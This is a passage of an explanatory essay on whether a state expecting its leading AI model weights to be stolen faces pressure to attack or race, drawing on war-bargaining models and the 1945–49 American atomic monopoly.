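# Use-it-or-lose-it pressure on an AI leader that expects its lead to be stolen

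## What it means to hold a lead that is expected to be stolen

Use-it-or-lose-it pressure is the incentive to use an advantage quickly because it is unlikely to last. A state faces this pressure if it has the most capable AI models and expects a rival to steal them within months. Its government might decide to act against the rival while it is still ahead. It might also decide that such a brief lead is hardly worth racing for, and the rival might see little reason to fear it.

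The usual example is the United States, with China as the rival. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, which Covino and Delaney wrote after the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, cited expert estimates that Chinese AI was only seven to ten months behind. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes American companies' technical secrets, and potentially their models, as poorly secured and easy to move across borders. The expectation of theft rests mostly on such judgements, since nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025.

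### Model weights and what a thief gets

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a very large file of numbers, the trained weights. In a 2024 study of how to secure these weights, RAND, an American research organisation, called them the "crown jewels" of an AI company's work.

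Anyone who gets into the right computer can copy a model's weights, and the owner's copy still works. Unlike a stolen blueprint, which still has to be built, the weights are a finished product, and whoever loads them onto suitable chips has a working model. The owner cannot get the stolen copy back. Bengio and colleagues make this point about weights that developers publish, and it holds at least as well for a copy on a foreign government's machines.

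The thief gets everything the model could do on the day of the theft, and can use it without the safeguards that limit the owner's customers. Developers monitor their models for misuse and train them to refuse dangerous requests. The thief can retrain the stolen model until it no longer refuses, and nobody outside can monitor how it is used.

The main thing the thief still needs is chips, because running a trained model (inference) takes a great deal of computing power. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run millions of copies of it at once. A thief with a tenth of the chips can run roughly a tenth as many. Ord argues that theft loses value if developers improve their models mainly by spending more computing power on each task. If each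 task takes a hundred times more computing power, the same chips can run only one per cent as many copies. The thief has still saved only the cost of training, which is much smaller than the cost of running a widely used model. Ord expects the effects to be less clear if the extra computing power goes into training the next model. His argument also concerns large-scale use, and a state that wants help with one weapon design may need far fewer copies than a company with millions of customers.

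Stolen weights also give the thief little of the know-how needed to improve the model. They reveal the network's architecture, but they do not come with the training data, the training code or the engineers. In a separate report on what it calls algorithmic insights, the methods engineers use to improve AI systems, RAND notes that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Unless the thief can improve the stolen model, it will stay the same while the owner moves on to the next one.

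In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he calls hastily written, Banerjee agrees that weights alone reveal few research secrets, but adds that a thief capable of taking them has probably taken many of the secrets too. He sees more value in stealing a model that its developer uses internally and has not released. His example is a future model that makes AI research five times faster. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research by the same factor, which would help it keep catching up after the theft. Covino and Delaney also regard unreleased models as the real target, but because of the help they could give to China's armed forces and economy.

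A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training its own model on the other model's outputs, which is called distillation. A rival that has a stolen copy may still be some way from parity, the point at which it can do roughly what the leader can with AI.

### The months in between

Suppose the leader finishes a model in January and expects the rival to have a copy by July. Those six months are the theft lag. July is only a best guess, because the theft could happen in any month. The chance that it happens in a given month, if it has not happened yet, is the theft hazard. Suppose also that the rival needs until October to get the copy running on enough chips to matter. The leader's window of opportunity, when it is stronger relative to the rival than it expects to be later, then runs from January to October.

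With these invented dates, a rival seven to ten months behind would match the January model by its own efforts between August and November, so the theft hardly shortens the window. Expected theft changes the leader's calculations only if the lead would otherwise have lasted much longer, for instance because the rival is short of chips for training, or because AI has begun to speed up its own development and the gap is widening. The leader will also have a newer model by October, but whether that still gives it a lead that matters depends on what the January model can do.

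The leader may not even learn that its model has been stolen and its lead is over. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a secret passphrase into its model and later try the phrase on a suspected copy. That works if the thief offers the model to the public, but not if an intelligence service keeps the model to itself.

Before the theft, the leader has roughly six things it can do with its model:

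- It can attack the rival, or threaten to. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports a worry that very advanced AI could find and destroy a nuclear power's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a missile defence that nothing gets through. Either would take away the rival's ability to retaliate. The paper adds that some analysts are much less worried.
- It can sabotage the rival's AI programme, for example by disabling the data centres on which a stolen copy would run. This buys time, and the rival will probably rebuild.
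- It can bargain for a settlement while its hand is strong. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) expects states in a standoff over dangerous AI projects to have reason to accept transparency and verification, because both lower the risk of sabotage and attack. The difficulty is that a rival who expects to draw level in October has good reason to stall until then.
- It can harden its own defences, by having the model find flaws in its banks, power grid and military networks and repairing them before a copy helps the rival to find the same flaws. The repairs remain after the theft.
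- It can sell first. Banerjee expects a robbed company to release its best model and undercut the thief, since it has more chips and lower costs. Customers and revenue won in the meantime do not vanish when a copy turns up abroad.
- It can spend the time on safety, testing the model and delaying its use until the developers understand it better. What they learn lasts, but the months do not come back, and the thief is under no obligation to be equally careful.

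Exploiting a lead means turning a temporary advantage into lasting gains, which covers everything on the list except the last item. Only attack, coercion and sabotage directly harm the rival. A government that hurries to patch its power grid and one that launches a cyberattack are both using their lead before they lose it, but it would be strange to worry equally about both.

### The case for haste and the case for calm

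The argument that expected theft makes a leader rush is that the leader will never again be as strong, relative to this rival, as it is before the theft. It must therefore get now anything that the rival could resist with a copy of the model. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) comes close to this argument. It says that weights are easy to steal and that the first to deploy AI weapons may gain an irreversible advantage, which together create a "digital first-strike incentive". Its illustration is *AI 2027*, a scenario exercise in which a foreign power obtains the weights of a model named Agent-2 and a sprint to copy and scale up the system follows. This is weak evidence that a leader would rush before a theft, because the scenario is invented and its sprint comes after the leak. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also says that theft could wipe out years of advantage and make race dynamics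 worse, but it does not separate the effect of a theft from the effect of expecting one.

The argument that expected theft reduces the pressure to race applies before anyone has a lead. If the rival will soon have whatever the leader builds, the leader gains little by building it quickly and the rival has less reason to fear falling behind, so both can slow down. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) supplies the main premise, that stolen weights could let rivals close the gap quickly and at minimal cost, so an American crash programme might help the adversary's. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues similarly that attacks on a leading developer, or the threat of them, make a big advantage harder to reach, though it grants that none of its considerations are conclusive and that AI may yet help developers keep attackers out. Both papers argue against a policy of racing, which does not mean that governments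 will agree.

The two cases can both be right. A state might put less effort into gaining a lead it expects to lose, but still hurry more to use that lead if it gets it anyway.

### Where the phrase comes from

"Use it or lose it" is a phrase from Cold War nuclear strategy. A missile in a silo has a fixed location that an enemy can find, and incoming warheads could destroy it before it is launched. A government warned of an attack therefore has minutes to fire the missile or risk losing it.

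American nuclear planners worked on this problem for decades. The growth of Soviet missile forces raised pressure to launch American forces early, according to the National Security Archive's history of the subject. In 1958 President Eisenhower approved Positive Control, a system under which bombers could take off on warning and would turn back unless they received a further order to attack. Missiles cannot turn back, but a 1968 history by the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, still suggested that firing them on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarines that might hit the missile sites before launch, according to a document released by the National Security Archive (2019).

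The other answer was to build forces that could survive an attack, so that a government could wait without fear of losing them. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, found that just cutting the number of American and Soviet weapons would do little for stability and might harm it, because the type of weapon and how it was based mattered more.

The analogy between destroyed missiles and stolen weights fails here because the leader still has its model after a theft. It can run the model on all its chips and use it to defend itself or retaliate, so it has lost only exclusivity. That loss can be serious, but it leaves the leader facing an equal, whereas a state whose missiles were destroyed might have been disarmed. The leader also has months to think, while a missile commander had only minutes.

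### Prevention, pre-emption and windows

Strategists distinguish two reasons for attacking before the other side does. *Striking First*, a RAND study of American and Israeli cases between 1945 and 2002, defines them as pre-emption and prevention. A pre-emptive attacker believes the enemy is about to strike, and the study's model case is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. A preventive attacker faces a more distant threat: it expects the balance of power to shift against it and would rather fight sooner than later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981. International law accepts a truly pre-emptive attack as self-defence, but usually not a preventive one. Officials and analysts often confuse the two, according to the foreword to the strategist Colin Gray's monograph on preventive war.

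Window pressure is the incentive to act during a window of opportunity because waiting means acting from a weaker position. Its most violent result is a preventive attack, but it can also lead a state to rush a treaty or a product launch.

First-strike instability requires two sides that each fear the other will strike. Each would gain by striking first if it expected an attack, so each side's fear increases the other's. Powell, in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989), describes how this can happen even when no first strike could prevent terrible retaliation. If war looks likely enough and striking first helps at all, it may seem the least bad option. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) defines crisis stability as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first.

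The phrase "use it or lose it" is misleading here because it is borrowed from the missile commander's dilemma, which concerns pre-emption and first-strike instability. A leader that fears theft faces window pressure, and if it attacks, the attack is preventive. Only the leader is in a hurry, since a rival that expects to have a copy by July does best to keep quiet until then. But if the rival comes to believe that the leader will attack before July, it may consider striking first, and then both sides are in a hurry.

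*Striking First* judges such an attack by two factors: how much better off the attacker would be than if it waited for the enemy's blow, and how certain that blow is. A leader with a powerful model might gain a large advantage by striking first, but the rival's attack is far from certain, because the rival would have to steal the model, get the copy working and then choose to attack with it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives another reason to doubt that fear of a rival's AI would start a war, because policymakers with no experience of superintelligent AI are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and few would fight a nuclear-armed state over activity that looks harmless. That reason weakens as governments see more of what the systems can do.

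## When attacking beats waiting: a bargaining model of a spreading weapon

A leader that attacks to forestall a theft accepts the damage of a war now to avoid a loss that might come later. The war damages the rival too, so both governments would be better off agreeing at once to roughly the terms that fighting would have produced. The leader's expected decline therefore explains an attack only if something also stops the two sides from making a deal.

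### Why the rising side cannot buy peace

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Each expects 40 from war, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 40. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, and that essentially two things can keep rational governments from reaching one. First, they may hide or exaggerate their strength to get better terms, and so misjudge each other. Second, even if they know each other's strength, they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, because no higher authority will enforce it. Political scientists call this second obstacle a commitment problem.

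A state that expects to grow stronger has this problem. While it is weak, it would promise to keep its later demands modest, because that might prevent an attack. Once it is strong, it can demand more, and the declining state must give way or fight a war it is now less likely to win. The declining state foresees this. Even if the rising state gave up everything now in dispute, that might be worth less than what the declining state would lose in later years. If so, Fearon concludes, the declining state attacks, although neither government has misjudged the other and both would like to avoid the damage a war would do.

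The declining state fights because "it fears the peace it will have to accept", even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. Fearon's example is the American-led war over Kuwait. Iraq was not going to invade the United States, but controlling so much oil would have given it a great deal of bargaining power. An AI leader might similarly fear that a rival, once it has the model, will stop giving way in disputes over trade or territory.

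The speed of a power shift matters as well as its size. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that bargaining fails when the amount one side could secure by fighting rises from one period to the next by more than the two sides together save by staying at peace. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can offset each small step with a concession, but it cannot offset a large, sudden shift all at once. Stolen weights could produce a sudden shift, since the thief gets in a day what might otherwise take it years to develop.

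### A weapon that spreads by chance

In Fearon's model, both states know when power will shift, but a leader that fears theft can only guess. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) treats the date of the shift as random, which makes its model the closest fit to the problem of stolen weights.

In Bas and Coe's model, two states, only one of which has a new military technology, divide a prize that yields a benefit in every period. In each period one state proposes a division, and the other accepts it, refuses it peacefully or goes to war. If there is no war, the state without the technology has some probability of acquiring it before the next period. Bas and Coe name espionage as one way this can happen, so the probability corresponds to the theft hazard, except that in the model acquisition brings parity at once.

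War ends the game. The winner keeps the whole prize permanently, and both sides bear the costs of the war. If the technology spreads before anyone attacks, the balance of power moves to its new level and stays there. Because neither side fears a further shift, they adjust the division of the prize once if they need to and remain at peace.

The dangerous time is before that. The state without the technology can offer at most the whole prize in every period until it acquires the technology, after which it will demand a share that reflects its new strength. The leader goes to war if even this offer is worth less to it than fighting. Let p be the leader's chance of winning today, q its chance at parity, c each side's cost of war per period as a fraction of the prize, h the hazard, and δ the discount factor, which is the value today of a benefit of 1 in the next period. With equal costs on both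 sides, Bas and Coe's condition for war is:

p − c + [δ/(1 − δ)] · h · (p − q) > 1 + [δ/(1 − δ)] · h · 2c

If the shift in power, p − q, is no larger than the combined cost of war, 2c, the leader never attacks, even if it is certain to lose its advantage in the next period. If the shift is larger, the leader attacks only if the hazard is high enough. This is the basis for Bas and Coe's finding that war is more likely when the shift is large and probable. They add that the shift must also be durable, which their basic model assumes by making parity permanent.

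### An illustration with numbers

The following numbers are invented. The prize yields 1 a year and the discount factor is 0.9, so the whole stream of benefits is worth 10 today. War reduces each side's payoff by 1, equivalent to 0.1 a year forever. The leader would win a war with probability 0.9 today and 0.5 at parity. The theft hazard is the chance of theft per year.

War today is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 to the leader. The value of peace depends on what the leader can keep once the rival reaches parity. The rival could then get 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 by fighting, so the leader must leave it at least that much and can keep at most 6. If theft is certain within the year, the best peace gives the leader the whole prize this year and a share worth 6 from next year on, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. This is less than the 8 it expects from war, so the leader attacks.

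If theft is possible but not certain, the leader may enjoy the whole prize for longer. The best peace is then worth (1 + 0.9 × h × 6) / (1 − 0.9 × (1 − h)), where h is the hazard of theft. This is about 7.2 at a hazard of 0.25, still less than war, and about 8.1 at a hazard of 0.1, slightly more than war. War is worth more than peace when the hazard is above one in nine, so raising the hazard past that level turns peace into war even if nothing else changes.

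| Leader's chance of winning now | Its chance at parity | Yearly theft hazard | War now | Best peace | Leader prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | certain | 8.0 | 6.4 | war |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 8.0 | 7.2 | war |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 8.0 | 8.1 | peace |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | certain | 5.5 | 6.4 | peace |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | certain | 8.0 | 8.2 | peace |

Powell's condition gives the same answer for the top row. The rival could secure nothing by fighting today (0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0) but 4 by fighting next year, which is worth 3.6 today. Peace saves the two sides only 2 in total. The difference, 1.6, is the amount by which war beats the best peace.

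A theft expected in about six months belongs near the top row, since a monthly hazard of one in six adds up to nearly 0.9 over a year. The exact month hardly matters to such a leader compared with how much stronger the lead makes it. Expected theft can also weaken the case for attacking, because an army needs time to turn a model into weapons, plans and trained units. If the theft leaves so little time that the leader's chance of winning only reaches 0.65, war is worth 5.5 and peace is again the better choice, even though theft is certain. With these costs, an attack makes sense only if the leader's chance of winning is above 0.74.

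In the last row of the table, the rival steals the model but has too few chips to use it fully, so the leader would still win seven times in ten after the theft. The shift in power is then no larger than the combined cost of war, and the leader has no reason to attack, however soon the theft may come. The case for attacking therefore can't rest only on estimates of how quickly China could steal a model. A hawk also has to show that a few months of exclusive use would give the United States a decisive military advantage, and that a bare copy would take most of that advantage away. Both claims can be true, but whatever helps a thief use a copy quickly probably also helps the owner use the original quickly, and whatever slows one probably slows the other.

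One of Bas and Coe's own examples uses almost the same numbers as the top rows, with a hazard of 0.2 per period, and also ends in war. They match it to the Musket Wars in New Zealand, though they chose the numbers to show what can happen and did not estimate them from the history. In the early nineteenth century, European ships traded muskets to the Maori tribes of the northern coast, who then raided tribes that had none. The fighting lasted almost thirty years and by some estimates killed or drove out more than a quarter of the Maori population. Bas and Coe argue that the armed tribes expected the others to get muskets soon and wanted to win before they did. They also mention that muskets made attacking easier, and that potatoes, another European import, made long raids easier to supply. Tribes might have gone raiding for those reasons alone.

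### If parity does not last

AI models become outdated quickly, and a leader whose model has been copied may have a better one the next year. Brief parity harms the leader less than permanent parity, which should weaken its reason to attack. But it also gives the rival a temporary opportunity to attack. In an appendix, Bas and Coe let the balance of power shift repeatedly and find that either state becomes more willing to attack when the balance favours it and it expects to lose that advantage.

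Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that the rival has just reached parity and knows that the leader's next model will restore the leader's 0.9 chance of winning next year, this time permanently. War now is worth 4 to the rival. If it waits, the leader can offer it the whole prize this year, but from next year on will give it at most 0.2 a year. Peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to the rival, so it attacks. Staying ahead by replacing stolen models can therefore provoke an attack, at least if each copy gives the thief a real but temporary chance of winning.

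### Waiting for the last moment

In the illustration, the hazard is the same every year, but a rival's chance of success usually grows as its research advances or its spies gain more access. Bas and Coe show that a leader may then delay an attack because it would rather suffer the losses of war later.

Suppose the chance of theft is 5 per cent this year and 100 per cent next year. Attacking now is worth 8. Waiting a year, then attacking if the rival still doesn't have the model, is worth 1 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 8), or about 8.1. So the leader waits, accepting a 5 per cent chance that the rival steals the model first. Bas and Coe suggest that this kind of bad luck may help explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before it got the atomic bomb.

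The rival has good reason to hide its progress. If the leader can watch every step, it can attack just before the last one. If it sees nothing, it can only guess which year the last step will come, and the danger in any single year looks too small to justify a war. Inspections might help the rival, but simply saying that its progress is slow will not, because it would say the same if progress were fast.

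Secrecy eases the pressure on the leader in this way only when the technology is hard to acquire. A bomb programme can stall at many stages, and each takes time. Copying a file from a network that spies have already entered may take very little time. A leader that thinks its systems are already highly vulnerable faces a high risk of theft from the first day, and it gains nothing by waiting because no warning will come.

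In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) look at an earlier step, the rival's decision to invest in a new weapon. They argue that large, rapid shifts in power mostly come from such decisions and seldom from economic growth. If the stronger state can see the investment perfectly, the threat of a preventive attack deters the investment and there is no war. As the conflict-research blog Political Violence at a Glance explains, new weapons take years to build, so a stronger state that sees the work begin can strike before they are ready. War becomes possible when the investment may go unseen. The weaker state may then hope to present the stronger one with a finished weapon, and the stronger state, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence that the weapon exists.

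An attempt to steal weights is among the hardest investments to detect. If a government cannot tell when a theft begins, it cannot deter it by threatening to strike at that point. But running a stolen model on a large scale requires data centres, whose buildings, power lines and large numbers of chips are much easier to see. Part of the shift in power therefore still depends on visible investment that a threat can deter. A small weapons laboratory that needs only a few copies of the model, however, would escape notice.

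Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, presents another model, written with Bas, in which one state can invest in nuclear weapons and the other sees its efforts and progress only imperfectly. The model can produce surprise acquisitions, recurring crises over how far the programme has got, and preventive wars fought by mistake. Much depends on chance, including when the programme advances and when the other state finds out. Some states invest partly to get better terms for giving the programme up. A rival might steal an AI model for the same purpose, though it is hard to see how it could prove it had given up the copy.

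Debs and Monteiro have used their argument to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In a debate about it on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, a critic objected that a rational model can predict a preventive war and still not be the right model of that war. The same caution applies here, because with invented numbers it is easy to make the model predict either an attack or no attack.

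The models also assume that the two states want the same thing and cannot both have it. *Hedging for Better Bets* instead models a declining state that does not know whether its interests conflict with the rising state's, and that can respond with limited containment short of war. Containment reduces what a hostile rising state gains by pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of friendly aims. The declining state can then hold back from war even when power is shifting fast. Preventive war remains rational only when the declining state knows that the other's goals are incompatible with its own. On that view, an AI leader's certainty about what China wants is as dangerous as its estimate of when its model weights will be stolen.

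### Attacking before anyone is ahead

Bas and Coe also study the period before either state has the technology. War can break out even then, because the state that is likely to get it second may attack to avoid facing a stronger opponent later. A LessWrong post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, makes a similar claim about AI. It applies Fearon's argument to the years before one state develops artificial superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of what it calls pre-emptive war, although the war it describes would be preventive.

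Would expected theft reassure the state that is behind? Suppose two states are evenly matched, with the same costs and discounting as before, and one of them is sure to get the new model next year.

- If the model raises the leader's chance of winning to 0.9 and nobody ever steals it, the laggard's best peace is worth 2.8. War now is worth 4, so the laggard attacks.
- If the laggard is certain to steal the model a year after that, the leader will attack first, as in the top row of the table. The laggard can expect nothing from that war. Its best peace is now worth only 1, so it has even more reason to attack today.
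- If the lead would be so brief that the leader's chance only rises to 0.65, the leader will not attack. The laggard's best peace is worth about 5, and it stays at peace.

So expected theft reassures the laggard only if it also keeps the leader from using its lead. Bas and Coe argue more generally that the fear of a later preventive war can cause a war now.

Bas and Coe's example of a war that broke out before either side had the new weapon is the Six-Day War of 1967, which *Striking First* treated as pre-emptive. In their account, Israel was much closer to a nuclear weapon than Egypt, so Egypt had a motive to attack before Israel succeeded. Israel feared such an attack on its nuclear reactor at Dimona and struck first. Bas and Coe admit that historians dispute this reading. If it is right, window pressure on Egypt gave Israel a reason to pre-empt.

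### When both sides fear the first blow

First-strike instability can arise even between two states that expect to be as strong next year as they are today. In a simple game that shows this, each state must decide whether to strike or hold back without knowing what the other will do. If both hold back, each gets 0. A state that strikes while the other holds back gets −2, because even a successful attacker suffers losses. If both strike, each gets −6. A state that holds back while the other strikes gets −10.

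Both states do best if neither strikes. If a state is sure that the other will hold back, it holds back too, because it gets 0 instead of −2. If it is sure that the other will strike, it strikes and gets −6 instead of −10. If it thinks the other will strike with probability r, its expected payoff is −2 − 4r from striking and −10r from holding back, so it strikes if r is greater than one third.

Fearon doubts that this often causes wars. He argues that if both sides prefer peace as long as the other keeps it, they should be able to avoid war by communicating. Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, had suggested that fear could escalate between rational opponents, but Fearon cites Powell's 1989 article on crisis stability for the view that it does not. In a more extreme case, striking first improves a state's chances so much that it wants to attack whatever the other side intends.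 This requires that its chance of winning if it attacks exceed its chance if it is attacked by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of the prize. If each side's costs were a tenth of the prize, evenly matched states would need something like a 0.65 chance of winning when attacking and 0.35 when attacked. Fearon does not find leaders reasoning this way even in July 1914. He thinks it more plausible that an advantage to striking first makes other causes of war worse, because it leaves fewer settlements that both sides would keep.

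Powell treats war over a first-strike advantage and preventive war as two forms of one problem, because a state that waits gives the enemy the chance to strike first, and that alone shifts power towards the enemy. The practical difference is that under window pressure the leader loses strength because the rival acquires something, while under first-strike instability each side loses strength just by waiting.

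Theft alone does not create the second situation. Suppose that, in the same small game, the state that is struck first ends up no worse than if both had struck, at −6 instead of −10. Striking is still worth −2 − 4r, but holding back is now worth −6r, which is better unless an attack is certain, when the two are equal. The incentive to strike out of fear is gone. Theft of weights resembles this version of the game because it leaves the leader able to strike back.

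The incentive to strike first returns if the thief can also commit sabotage. Intruders who have got far enough into a developer's network to copy its model may be able to corrupt the original, shut down the data centres or leave hidden code to do so later. The leader would then lose its model when it most needed it, and being struck first would again be much worse than both sides striking together. Like the missile commander, the leader might feel pressed to use the model while it still worked. Data centres and power stations are more likely weak points than the weights, because spares are expensive, while backup copies of the weights are cheap and can be kept on a disk with no network connection. A rival that expects the leader to destroy its data centres also has a reason to use its stolen copy before the leader can stop it.

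### Can an attack stop a theft?

In Bas and Coe's model, war removes the loser from the contest and permanently ends the spread of the weapon. The leader can't reduce the risk of spread by guarding its secrets better, so it can only attack or wait.

A war on that scale would be worth fighting only if the losses were very small. In the illustration, with theft certain, peace becomes the better choice once each side's losses from the war exceed about 1.8, less than a fifth of everything in dispute. Losses in a nuclear war would be far larger. On these terms, an all-out attack on a nuclear-armed rival could therefore make sense only if the leader believed that its AI model had taken away the rival's power to retaliate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports this fear.

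Victory probably wouldn't stop the copying either. Spies can work from anywhere, and they may have taken the weights before the war starts. A government can hide a stored copy or give it to an ally, so the victor could never be sure of having found them all. If the rival's successors or allies reach parity the year after the leader wins, the leader gets 6.4 instead of 10. If the chance of this is about one half or more, the attack is worth no more than the best peace. Attacking would also lose the leader goodwill, which may make more people willing to steal from it.

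An attack could more plausibly stop a rival from using what it has stolen. The leader can't reach the stolen file, but the machines that run it are large, expensive and in known places. Bas and Coe mention limited attacks of this kind in a footnote but leave them out for simplicity, reasoning that states would launch them for the same reasons as a full war. But the attacker's losses would be very different. In the illustration, sabotage that reliably kept the rival from parity would be better for the leader than a full war if the leader lost less than 0.2 a year by it, and better than the best peace if it lost less than 0.36 a year. The leader would have to repeat the sabotage every year, against a rival that spreads out its data centres, buries them and perhaps fights back.

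The possibility of sabotage also affects when the leader would attack. Bas and Coe assume that once the rival has the technology, power shifts too quickly for the leader to respond. With the invented dates used earlier, the rival steals the model in July but cannot run it on enough chips until October. A leader that detects the theft in July still has three months to act against the data centres, so it need not attack in the spring to prevent a theft that may never happen. A leader that expects to detect the theft too late, or never, doesn't have this reason to wait.

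## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Soviet spies had been inside the project that built them, the Soviet Union was working on its own bomb, and some Americans wanted to attack before it succeeded. The United States did not attack. This is the closest case to that of an AI leader whose models may be stolen. How much this restraint proves depends on whether American leaders expected the theft, because a theft they did not expect could not have pressured them to attack.

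### What the spies took

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme in which Britain and Canada took part, had to produce enough plutonium or uranium-235, the explosive material in an atomic bomb, and design a weapon around it. Soviet spies obtained information useful for both tasks.

The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to America with the British team. In 1944 he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, the method of separating uranium that the United States later relied on, and from August 1944 to June 1946 he worked at the bomb design laboratory at Los Alamos. In *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy judged that Fuchs had done more damage than any other spy in history. The report also covered David Greenglass, an army machinist who sketched moulds for the bomb's explosive lenses, and Allan Nunn May,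 a British physicist who handed over samples of uranium.

The committee did not mention Theodore Hall, a second physicist at Los Alamos. According to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a US Energy Department history, Hall contacted Soviet intelligence in November 1944 and supplied data on implosion, which uses ordinary explosives to squeeze a plutonium core. His material confirmed and supplemented what Fuchs sent. The public learned of him only in the mid-1990s, when the American government released Soviet cables it had decoded. As late as 2019, two historians identified another spy, a man named Seborer, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

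Most of these people volunteered out of conviction. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass were at Los Alamos at the same time without knowing about one another. The Federation of American Scientists suggests some of the spies may have wanted to create a balance of terror quickly, to rule out a Western preventive war. If so, they helped end America's lead because they feared America would exploit it.

The first Soviet bomb was virtually identical in design to the one the Americans tested in July 1945. In AI terms, the theft lag was close to zero, since the Soviet Union had most of the knowledge it needed by the end of 1945. Parity was still years away because the spies had stolen only the design. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov, interviewed for *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017), a book extract in Salon, pointed out that the Soviet Union had to make the explosives, the reactors and the plutonium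 itself.

Flerov thought the spies had saved one or two years at most. Other estimates are close to his:

- The Joint Committee put the gain from Fuchs, Greenglass, May and the physicist Bruno Pontecorvo at 18 months or more. It reasoned that the American project would have been about that far ahead if it had known early in the war what the Soviet Union learned by the end of 1945.
- OSTI gives at least 12 to 18 months.
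- Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, credited Fuchs alone with one to two years, according to a newspaper report of November 1950, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*.
- History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs.

These estimates are guesses about what Soviet scientists would have worked out for themselves, and people had reasons to guess high or low. When former Soviet intelligence officers claimed in the 1990s that their information had made the bomb possible, angry scientists published the secret record to show how much they had done on their own. But if the estimates are roughly right, the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951 even without spies.

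### When Americans expected a Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, earlier than almost every American forecast had predicted. The historian Michael Gordin collects many of these forecasts in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the CIA's.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb |
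|---|---|---|
| Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | in 15 to 20 years, if it worked in complete secrecy |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | in perhaps 6 years |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | in 5 years |
| CIA | October 1946 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| CIA | December 1947 | probably not before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly not before 1970 |
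| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | by January 1951 |
| CIA | July 1948 | most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

The CIA repeated its last forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. According to the National Security Archive, some of its analysts repeated it again in September, three days before President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded a bomb. Truman had thought the Soviets would never build a bomb, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos, expected in 1948 that it would take them a long time, and later admitted this was "a bad guess".

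Gordin noticed that people with more access to secrets tended to be further off in their estimates of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. Groves knew, as most of the physicists did not, that an Anglo-American trust under his control had bought up 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. He also thought little of Soviet industry. The shortage of uranium and the weakness of Soviet industry did slow the project, which finished twenty months behind its own schedule, according to the historian David Holloway. But Groves was thinking of a normal economy, whereas Stalin could send prospectors across Central Asia, strip factories from Eastern Europe and let civilians go without.

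The CIA made the same mistake about uranium, despite having good evidence against it. In the winter of 1946–47 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use except in turning uranium ore into metal, and the quantity implied that the Soviet Union might be producing 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts estimated Soviet ore from pre-war geological surveys and decided that there was too little to support such a programme. The surveys had missed deposits in the Urals that the Soviet Union was already mining.

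Forecasters were also under little pressure to be exact, and they rarely specified whether they meant a working reactor, a test or a usable arsenal. Gordin describes how "five years" became a stock answer that people gave in 1945, 1947 and 1949. A government that relied on that answer would have believed every year that it still had plenty of time.

### Did anyone expect theft?

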